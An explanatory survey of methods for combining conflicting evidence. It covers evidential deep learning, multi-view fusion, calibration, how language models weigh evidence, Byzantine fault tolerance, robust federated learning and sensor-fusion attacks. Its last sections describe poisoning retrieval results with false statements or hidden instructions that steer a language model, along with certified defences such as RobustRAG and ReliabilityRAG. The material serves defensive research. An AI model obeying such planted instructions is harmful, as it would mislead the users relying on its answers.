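Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, trains a single network to output an amount of evidence for each answer as well as a probability. The amount for answer *k*, written *e*ₖ, is zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. If there are *K* answers and the parameters add up to *S*, then

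probability of answer *k* = (*e*ₖ + 1) ÷ *S*

uncertainty *u* = *K* ÷ *S*.

When there are two possible answers, the first formula is the same as the coin formula, with evidence in place of tosses. The uncertainty *u* is 1 with no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence builds up. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit, still uses *u* as the method's measure of model uncertainty.

The first three rows of the table use examples from *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), and the last row adds a conflict between two answers.

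| Evidence for three answers | Probabilities | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20, 20, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.07 |

An ordinary classifier would give the second and third rows the same output. But *u* alone does not reveal a conflict, since it is equally low when the evidence is clear and when it is split between two answers. A low *u* together with evenly matched probabilities indicates a conflict. This pattern can occur when two clear sources contradict each other or when one blurry photo fits both answers, so a system has to keep its sources separate to tell these cases apart.

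### Combining views that disagree

Han and colleagues do keep them separate. They train one network for each view of an object, such as two kinds of scan of the same patient, because the more informative scan varies from patient to patient. Each network's output becomes a mass of *e*ₖ ÷ *S* on each answer and a mass of *u* on "undecided". Dempster's rule then combines the views. The combined uncertainty is

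*u* = *u*₁*u*₂ ÷ (1 − *C*),

where *C* is the conflicting mass that the rule discards.

Suppose there are two possible answers and two views, each with 18 units of evidence for one answer and none for the other. Each view then has a *u* of 0.10. If the views support the same answer, the combined *u* is 0.01. If they support opposite answers, *C* is 0.81 and the combined *u* is 0.05, so the stated uncertainty falls by about half even though the views completely contradict each other. Under this rule, the combined *u* can never exceed the smaller of the two views' *u* values, because *C* is at most (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂).

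Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object to this with the example of two people who watch someone draw a red ball from a box. One sees red and the other, who is colour-blind, sees green. If nobody knows that either is colour-blind, hearing from both should not make the colour more certain. Their own rule averages the two views' evidence, which gives

*u* = 2*u*₁*u*₂ ÷ (*u*₁ + *u*₂).

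Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, object that averaging can raise uncertainty even when two views agree. If the views agree and have uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.8, the average rule gives 0.436, which is higher than the more certain view's 0.3. Their method combines brain and eye-movement signals. It multiplies the uncertainties when the views agree, uses Xu and colleagues' formula when they conflict completely, and mixes the two rules when they conflict partially.

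| Rule | Combined *u* if the views agree | If they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule (Han and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Averaging (Xu and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Depends on conflict (Tian and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Each view started with a *u* of 0.10, so none of these rules raises the uncertainty when two equally confident views contradict each other. Under averaging, *u* does not depend on which answers the views support, much as the error in inverse-variance weighting does not depend on the readings. Averaging rightly adds no confidence for a copied view, but it also adds none for an independent view that agrees. Xu and colleagues' version of the rule combines views one pair at a time, so the last of three views gets half the weight and the result depends on their order. Averaging all three at once would fix this.

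A separate measure of conflict is more informative. Xu and colleagues multiply the distance between two views' probabilities by how certain both views are. For the two opposed views in the example, this gives 0.73 out of 1. When they altered one of six views of handwritten digits, the measure clearly showed the conflict.

They also tested accuracy after adding noise to some views and replacing others with views of a different kind of object.

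| Data | Han and colleagues' method, normal → conflicting | Xu and colleagues' method, normal → conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% → 92.8% | 99.4% → 94.4% |
| Birds | 90.6% → 73.4% | 98.5% → 76.5% |
| Human actions | 65.2% → 47.2% | 90.8% → 70.8% |
| Scenes | 67.7% → 42.3% | 76.2% → 57.0% |
| Objects | 92.8% → 90.2% | 95.4% → 92.4% |
| Faces | 91.9% → 61.7% | 94.7% → 84.0% |

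Xu and colleagues' method was more accurate than the older method throughout, but conflict lowered its accuracy by fewer percentage points on only three of the six datasets. On the bird and human-action datasets, it already led in the normal data. Xu and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates only with noise, and *u* rose as the noise grew. This shows that *u* responds to poor data, but not that it responds to two clear views that contradict each other.

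### Do the amounts of evidence mean anything?

In the coin formula, *S* grows with the number of tosses. A network has no such count, so its *S* depends on how the developer trains it. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analysed the two main kinds of loss function and found a problem with each.

One kind of loss scores only the average prediction. For the blurry photo that 60% of annotators labelled "cat", Dirichlet parameters of 6 and 4 predict 0.6, and so do 600 and 400. Both pairs give the same loss, so training doesn't favour either. The second kind averages the loss over the whole distribution, so any spread increases it. This loss is 0.726 with parameters of 6 and 4 but 0.674 with 600 and 400. Training therefore pushes the parameters up without limit, however few labels there were.

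Developers add a penalty to stop this, but the stated uncertainty then depends on how strong they make the penalty. Jürgens and colleagues call the result an "uncertainty budget". To check it, they trained an ordinary network 100 times, each time on a fresh sample of artificial data, and measured how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' stated uncertainty differed substantially from this variation, especially where there were no training data.

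Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what many of these methods learn from unlimited data. With a commonly used penalty of strength λ, each answer's parameter settles at 1 + (the answer's share of the labels)/λ. If λ is 0.1, the blurry photo gets parameters of 7 and 5, and a photo that everybody labels "cat" gets 11 and 1. Each pair adds up to 12, so *u* is 0.17 for both photos, and ten thousand more labels would not change it. That makes *u* a poor measure of model uncertainty, which more data should reduce.

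Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* that the method mixes data uncertainty with model uncertainty, and they suspect that the penalty is the cause. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the stated uncertainty can even rise with more data. The Dirichlet distribution is also restrictive. It can give two inputs the same pattern of uncertainty even when repeated runs of a model disagree about them in very different ways, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out.

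Supporters can reply that the numbers are useful without being exact. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but uses the method as a heuristic, with a penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Jürgens and colleagues agree that many tasks need only a ranking. To find unfamiliar inputs, for example, a model only needs to give a fox a higher *u* than a cat.

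That defence works for flagging inputs, but deciding how much new evidence it should take to overturn an answer requires knowing the actual amount of uncertainty. Shen and colleagues propose training several models on resampled data, then teaching one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This restores model uncertainty but also requires much of the computation that evidential learning was meant to save.

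### Guarantees that hold only on average

Developers can also check stated probabilities against results. A model is calibrated if its answers are right 80% of the time when it states 80%, and likewise for every other probability. Because calibration is averaged over all cases with the same stated probability, it can hide a serious problem with how the model handles conflicting evidence.

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. In 900 cases the sources agree, and the model is right in 846 of them, or 94%. In the other 100 the sources conflict, and it is right in 54. It is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases overall, so it is perfectly calibrated at 90%, even though 90% is far too high when the sources conflict.

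Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee but has the same weakness. It turns any model's output into a set of answers that contains the correct one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The developer takes labelled examples the model has not trained on and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The developer then sets a threshold so that about 90% of these scores are at or below it, with a small correction for the number of examples. For a new case, the system returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

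The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but only if new cases come from the same mix as the examples. It also covers only the average across all cases. As in the example above, the sets could contain the correct answer in 94% of cases without conflict and 54% of cases with it. If conflicts rose from a tenth of cases to half, the overall rate would fall from 90% to 74%.

A developer can reduce the problem by setting a separate threshold for conflicting cases. This requires enough labelled examples of such cases and a way to recognise them before the system answers. The guarantee also applies to the assigned labels, which may be wrong. If annotators label most memos of a certain layout as letters, the sets for those memos will reliably contain "letter".

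Evidential networks need a different check because ordinary calibration tests the probability but not the amount of evidence behind it. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little attention to whether estimates of model uncertainty are accurate, and proposes a form of calibration for them.

### How much evidence is a language model's answer worth?

Researchers can also test a language model's answer by adding new evidence and seeing how much the answer changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They distinguish a belief's content, the model's current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations that prediction is worth.

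They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the results of up to 64 tosses. In one version the model read every outcome in order, and in another it read only the totals. They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads. If the final estimate changes by *a* for each unit of change in the old proportion of heads, and by *s* for each unit of change in the new proportion, then *m* new tosses give a weight of

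*w* = *m* × *a* ÷ *s*.

After 64 old and 16 new tosses, *a* is 64 ÷ 82 and *s* is 16 ÷ 82 under Bayes' rule, so *w* is 64. The list and the totals contain the same information about the coin, so both should have this weight.

The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads. The table shows how much 64 tosses counted as evidence.

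| Model | List, next 100 | Totals, next 100 | List, next toss | Totals, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Unreadable | Unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
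| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight given to the old evidence ranged from 20 to 53 tosses for the list and from 9 to 151 for the totals. Suppose half of 64 tosses were heads, and then 12 of the next 16 were. The correct estimate of the chance of heads is 55%. A Bayesian observer who counted the first 64 tosses as only 9 would estimate 65%, and one who counted them as 151 would estimate 52%.

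Larger models were no closer to the right weight. On average, the weights were off by a factor of 2.1 in the six smaller models and 2.5 in the three largest. The pattern did change with size, as the three largest models gave the list and the totals similar weights on the next-toss question, though both were much too low.

A more direct comparison used lists and totals that had led a model to nearly the same estimate. After the same sixteen tosses, the estimates of four of the six smaller models moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model had started with totals as when it had started with a list. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate moved 2.5 times as far when it had started with a list. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved equally far in both cases.

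The models also fail a version of the wording test, because the layout of the tosses affected their estimates. When the researchers added the sixteen outcomes to the end of the original line instead of starting a new one, the added outcomes had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next outcome. In several models, giving the new tosses as totals moved the estimate about twice as far as listing them.

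Li and colleagues also replaced the tosses with a report from a source that had been right either 95% or 55% of the time. A Bayesian observer would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its claim once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they tested in detail, only Qwen3-32B did both.

Li and colleagues think the models work out the weight of the evidence each time by rereading the text, instead of keeping a running count. Two further experiments support this. When they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from the later stages of Llama-3.1-8B's processing, the outcomes' effect on its prediction fell to 34% of its former size and their weight fell to 29%. They also steered models' activations to produce the prediction that a different list would have produced. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of this change, while an unrelated passage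 of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change lasted at least as well as a belief based on real tosses.

Reasoning before answering largely corrected how much weight the models gave the evidence. Three of the open models wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated the answer. For these models, 64 tosses then counted as much as 58 to 67 tosses should, whether they were listed individually or given as totals. The models still made counting errors. After a list of 64 tosses, the final answer matched the true totals in only 64% to 79% of responses, compared with 94% to 99% when the model was given the totals. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that affected the answer, it followed its own wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Counting also made responses long, with a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model.

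Leading commercial models did better. Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, though Claude's reasoning could not be turned off. GPT-6 Sol gave the list 67 to 72 but the totals only 39 to 49. So not all language models show the gap, but the companies do not publish enough to explain why their models do better.

The study used coin tosses, which are much simpler than conflicting documents, and did not test retrieval. But many chatbots replace long conversations with summaries, and the results suggest that a summary can preserve an answer while making it too easy or too hard to change. Developers can check for this by adding the same contradictory evidence after the summary and after the original conversation, then comparing how much the answer changes.

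### When models decline to answer

The table shows the average probability that 13 models gave to "Can't be answered". Schuster and colleagues tested the models with two conflicting tables, and this was the right choice whenever neither had a named source.

| Model | No sources named | Sources named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
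| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| The other eight | 0.2–9.1% | 0.2–12.1% |

Naming the sources gives a model some reason to prefer one table, so it should lower the probability of declining, but it did so in only three models. Model size did not reliably predict that probability either. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 both gave declining a probability of 0.2%. These older models answered without reasoning first, so newer ones may decline more often.

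Software can decide whether to answer or abstain by applying a threshold to the model's output, rather than relying on the model to abstain. The threshold should apply to the probability, not to the evidential *u*. In the example of two opposed views, each answer has a probability of 0.5, so a system that required 0.75 would abstain. A system that abstained only when *u* was above 0.2 would answer under all three combination rules. The amount of evidence is more useful for deciding what to do next. If there is little evidence, the system can collect more data, and if there is plenty on both sides, it can ask a person to examine the sources.

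A probability threshold works only if the probabilities are right for conflicting cases. The calibrated model assigned a 90% probability to its answers on conflicts but was right on 54% of them. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model would answer every conflict and lose an average of 0.84 points on each. Calibrating conflicts separately would lower the probability to 54%, and the model would abstain.

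Abstaining whenever a panel of models disagrees can leave people with a lot of work. Kohli's figures for the first set of sentence pairs imply that the nine models were unanimous on only about a third of them. If the system answered only those, its error rate would fall from 28% to 9.1%, but a person would have to handle the other two thirds.

Developers can also train a model to decline by giving it examples of unresolvable conflicts with "Can't be answered" as the correct response. On their own, these examples could teach it to decline whenever two documents differ, so the training data should also include nearly identical conflicts that one added detail resolves, such as a date showing that one document is outdated. It should include copied reports too, since these made phi4 much less likely to decline.

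## What if a source is contradictory on purpose?

The errors considered so far were mostly accidents, which do not depend on how a system combines its sources. But an attacker who controls a source can study the combining rule and then choose the report that does the most damage.

Suppose five sensors measure the same distance and report 10, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 100 m. Their mean is 28.0 m, which is far from every reading. If the 100 was a random glitch, later glitches might be low, and averaging over time would cancel part of the error. An attacker can make every false reading high, and can also choose the mean. Reporting 59.8 m instead of 100 m would have made it exactly 20 m.

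The median, the middle reading when sorted, is 10.1 m. It would still be 10.1 m if the 100 were a million, and it stays between 10 and 10.1 m whatever the fifth sensor reports.

The breakdown point of a combining rule is the largest share of sources that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the result arbitrarily wrong. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls it a standard measure of robustness. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad source can shift it by any amount. The median's is just under half. With five sensors, the median stays within the range of the honest readings if two sensors are hostile, but three can move it anywhere. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest, falls in between. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five readings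 here gives 10.1 m and protects against one hostile sensor.

A high breakdown point limits the damage, but the damage can still be large. If the four honest readings were 6, 9, 11 and 14 m, a hostile fifth reading could put the median anywhere from 9 to 11 m. The median also wastes information when nobody is attacking. With many readings and bell-curve errors, it needs about 57% more readings to be as precise as the mean.

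An attacker can also exploit source weighting. If a system accepts the error each sensor reports for itself, a hostile camera in the earlier example could claim an error of 0.1 m instead of 2 m and move the estimate from 42 m to 49.9 m. A good track record is safer evidence, but an attacker can build one by answering unimportant questions correctly. Suppose a source has been right 90% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that it is hostile on this question and would report A whatever the truth. Its report of A then multiplies the odds of A by (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2), or about 3.3, instead of 9.

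### How many honest sources does a vote need?

Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives the number of computers that must run the same program to tolerate up to *f* faulty ones. If faulty computers may return any answer, a majority vote needs 2*f* + 1 computers, so that *f* + 1 correct answers outnumber *f* false ones. If they stop instead of returning false answers, *f* + 1 computers are enough, because any answer that arrives is correct.

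This count assumes that all the correct computers return the same answer. Honest annotators, documents and models don't always agree, so a vote among them needs a larger honest majority. If one of three sources always lies and the other two are each independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right only when both honest sources are, which happens 81% of the time. The vote is then less accurate than either honest source alone. With four such honest sources and one liar, the majority is right 95% of the time.

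Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that the requirement rises to 3*f* + 1 when nobody outside the group counts the votes and the parties, who may lie to one another, have to agree among themselves. They described the problem using generals, some of them traitors, who coordinate an attack by messenger. Engineers have since used "Byzantine" for any component that may behave arbitrarily.

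Three devices cannot guarantee that they will act on the same decision if one of them may be compromised and send false messages. Suppose a radar sends a reading to two computers, which must make the same decision. The first computer receives "brake" from the radar, but the second computer reports that the radar sent it "drive on". Either the radar sent different messages or the second computer's report is false, and the first computer cannot tell which. It has to brake in case the radar is working correctly. By the same reasoning, the second computer has to follow whatever the radar sent it. If the radar is the compromised device, one computer can therefore brake while the other drives on.

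A third computer solves this. Each computer passes what it received to the other two and takes the majority of the three values it then holds. If the radar is honest and one computer lies, each honest computer holds two true copies and one false one. If the radar lies, the three honest computers all hold the same three values and make the same decision.

| Faulty parties | Needed if they only stop | Needed for a majority vote | Needed to agree without signatures |
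|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit of 3*f* + 1. No computer can then fake a message from the radar, and two different messages with the radar's signature prove that the radar is faulty. This result still assumes that messages arrive and that the parties notice when one is missing.

However, sources can agree and still be wrong. A radar that sends everyone the same false reading passes every check above, so Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate input devices for important inputs. These counts also apply only to parties under separate control. One person can run ten websites, and has a reason to do so because language models tend to believe repeated claims.

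### Robust training with untrusted participants

In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals or phones, train one model without sharing their data. Each works out how the model's numbers should change to fit its own data and sends this update to a server, which usually averages the updates. Because one server combines all the updates, the relevant limit on hostile participants is half rather than a third. But Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average tolerates even one hostile participant, because that participant can set the average to any value, just as one sensor could set the mean.

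They proposed a rule called Krum, which picks one update that has close neighbours. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) describes how it works. With *n* participants, up to *f* of them hostile, the server adds up the distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total. Krum needs at least 2*f* + 3 participants. For the five distance readings with *f* = 1, the totals are 0.2 for 10 and 10.1, 0.3 for 9.9 and 10.2, and 179.7 for 100, so Krum would choose 10 or 10.1.

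Two other rules treat each number in the update separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that the sources sent for that number, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

Krum's guarantee weakens as attackers approach half of the participants. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyzes a slightly adapted version with *n* participants, *f* of them attackers. It proves that the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is at most 6 × (1 + *f* ÷ (*n* − 2*f*)) times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. With 100 participants, the multiplier is 6.75 for 10 attackers, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49. The bound also grows with the spread of the honest updates, so it is loose when honest participants differ a lot.

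### When honest participants hold different data

Honest sources often differ. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that most guarantees assume that honest updates cluster tightly, but a hospital's scans reflect the patients in its region. When honest updates form several groups, Krum may switch between the groups or mistake an attack placed in the middle for the consensus.

Robust rules can do harm even when there is no attacker. Suppose five honest hospitals each treat one rare disease that the others never see, and each hospital's update raises only the number for its own disease, by 1. Averaging the updates raises all five numbers by 0.2. The coordinate-wise median raises none, because four of the five values for each disease are zero. Krum keeps one hospital's update and discards the other four.

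*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that no cleverer rule can fully escape this. It assumes that the honest updates' average squared distance from their own average is at most *G*² + *B*² times the squared length of that average. The breakdown point is then

1 ÷ (2 + *B*²),

instead of a half. It is a third when *B* is 1 and a sixth when *B* is 2, and the paper gives a method that reaches the limit. In the hospital example, the average squared distance is 0.8 and the squared length of the average is 0.2. If that ratio held throughout training with *G* at zero, *B*² would be 4, and no method could guarantee a useful result for every problem with that much variation once one participant in six was hostile. A single attacker beside the five hospitals would be enough.

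Hostile updates are hard to filter out because an attacker can send an update that an honest but unusual participant might have sent. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes hostile updates as harder to distinguish from honest ones as the participants' data diverge. Suppose 10% of participants are honest but have unusual data, 1% are hostile, and both groups send updates far from the rest. An outlying update is then ten times as likely to be honest as hostile, so a rule that drops outliers mostly removes honest participants' updates. Filtering annotators can exclude a sincere minority in the same way.

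A small trusted dataset can help where an honest majority is not enough. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) cites FLTrust, which relies on such a dataset held by the server. The server can compute its own update from this data and give more influence to participants whose updates point in a similar direction. But if the trusted data contain no patients with a rare disease, updates from the hospital that treats them may still look suspicious.

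Another approach reduces the need for participants to agree by having them share only part of a model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) use robust aggregation to jointly train the part that extracts features, while each participant keeps its own output layer. They prove an error bound without the permanent error that comes from forcing different participants to share a whole model. The remaining error shrinks with more data per participant and more training. The method still has to limit hostile influence on the shared part, and it assumes that the same features suit every participant.

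### Attacks on cameras and radar

A car with one camera and one radar can't settle a disagreement between them by majority vote. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five fusion models, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They simulated eight kinds of interference with the camera images, such as blur and distortion, and three with the radar data: wrong distances, false echoes and missing echoes. They attacked only one sensor at a time.

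The table shows how the strongest vertical motion blur and the largest radar distance errors affected four of the models. Some models had different clean scores in the two sets of tests, so percentage changes are the fairer comparison.

| Model | Measure | Camera attack | Radar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | Detection score | −25% | −8% |
| RADIANT | Detection score | −25% | −4% |
| Cam&mmWave | Average depth error | +412% | +13% |
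| DORN | Average depth error | +333% | +17% |

Even the mildest of the three levels of motion blur lowered the two detection scores by 14% and 20% and more than tripled Cam&mmWave's depth error. By contrast, adding 10% false radar echoes slightly raised both scores, so some of the radar effects are probably no larger than chance variation.

The models resist radar attacks mainly because they rely so little on radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors usually propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar echoes that match. This discards many false echoes, but because these designs trust the camera without checking whether it is reliable, they may also discard true echoes when the camera is attacked.

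The researchers suggest comparing the gap between the sensors' distance estimates with the sensors' stated errors. As with gating, a large gap shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault.

Their proposed defence therefore adds a third source, a prediction from recent scenes and the car's own movement. If the radar puts another car at 40 m, the camera puts it at 50 m and the prediction is 41 m, the radar differs from the prediction by 1 m and the camera by 9 m, so the system would shift weight to the radar. If one sensor became useless, the system would switch to a path that depends mainly on the other. The defence assumes that the recent scenes were not attacked, since an attacker who shifts the readings gradually could shift the prediction too. A car that suddenly cuts in would also contradict the prediction.

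Zhou and colleagues proposed this defence but did not build or test it. They measured how much damage attacks do, but not how much the defence would prevent. SARFusion's selector is similar and helped when tested in fog, but fog does not adapt to the detector. The attacks in Zhou and colleagues' study did not adapt either, and an attacker who tailored the interference to a particular model might do more damage.

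### Answering from each document separately

An attacker who gets one page into a chatbot's search results can put false statements or hidden instructions in it. When the model reads all the pages together, that page can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

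For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages. If the other nine produce six votes for A and three for B, the attacker can raise B only to four, so A wins whatever the tenth passage contains. If the nine split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so A is no longer guaranteed to win.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and has the model write the final answer from only the frequent keywords. Another version adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word when given each passage separately. Both versions limit the influence of any one passage.

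These limits let the researchers work out every answer an attacker could cause on a test question. They certify the question if all of those answers are correct. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, using majority voting for multiple choice and keywords for the other tasks.

| Task | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified against one hostile passage in ten |
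|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, general questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

A certified accuracy of 34% means that the researchers could not rule out a successful attack on the other 66% of questions. In tests with two kinds of attack, RobustRAG still answered 64% of the short news questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval fell to 1% and 9%. The certificate describes accuracy on a test set. Computing it requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so a user cannot use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

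The guarantee holds only if useful, genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, and irrelevant passages do not help. If only three of ten retrieved passages contain the answer, three malicious passages are enough to break the guarantee. The method also cannot guarantee a true answer when the genuine passages share a mistake.

Separating the passages has drawbacks. On Mistral-7B, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, and the version that adds up probabilities lost 7 percentage points on short news answers even without an attack. Processing passages in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the certified protection, because one hostile passage then affects its whole group. The method is also poorly suited to questions that require facts from several passages, which Xiang and colleagues did not test.

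### Search rank as an anchor

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, try to avoid losing information by using the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model marks each pair of answers that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the system chooses the one with higher-ranked search results.

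The table compares the methods on GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained hostile instructions in two of the three tests.

| Task and method | No attack | Top document hostile | Bottom document hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News: RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News: ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies: ordinary retrieval | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
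| Biographies: RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies: ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG lowers quality even without an attack, most clearly on the biographies, where it lost about 20 points. ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the original quality, but its guarantee has more conditions. At most a fifth of the documents may be hostile, the contradiction detector must rarely err, and the chance of success approaches certainty only as the number of documents grows. A perfect detector would raise the limit on hostile documents to just under half.

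The two papers disagree about whether to trust search rank, although they share several authors. The earlier one assumes attackers can manipulate rank and does not rely on it. The later one argues that a high position is hard to obtain because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. For larger collections, it gives rank much more weight by drawing 20 random pairs from 50 documents, with each document 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one above it. The top document then appears in about four of the 20 pairs, while the last has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any. This protects well against a hostile page at the bottom of the results but poorly against one at the top. On general questions, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini was 68.6% when the last document was hostile and 60.8% when the first was.

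Asking the model to judge reliability is a much weaker defence. AstuteRAG, which *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses for comparison, has the model combine its memory with the documents, identify conflicts and answer from what seems most reliable. In tests by Shen and colleagues, one hostile document at the top cut AstuteRAG's accuracy on news questions from 66% to 3% with Llama 3.2 3B, and from 60% to 45% with GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may resist such documents better, but AstuteRAG doesn't limit how much one document can change the answer.

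Defences that combine separate answers work only while few hostile documents get through, so they also depend on earlier filtering. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act during retrieval, reranking or generation, or trace the cause afterwards. *PRA-RAG* (2026) shows how much the earlier stages can matter. It samples groups of three from eight retrieved texts and combines the results. In its default test, one of the eight texts is hostile, so 35 of the 56 possible groups (62.5%) contain no hostile text. If a second hostile text gets through, only 20 of the 56 groups are clean, which is no longer a majority.
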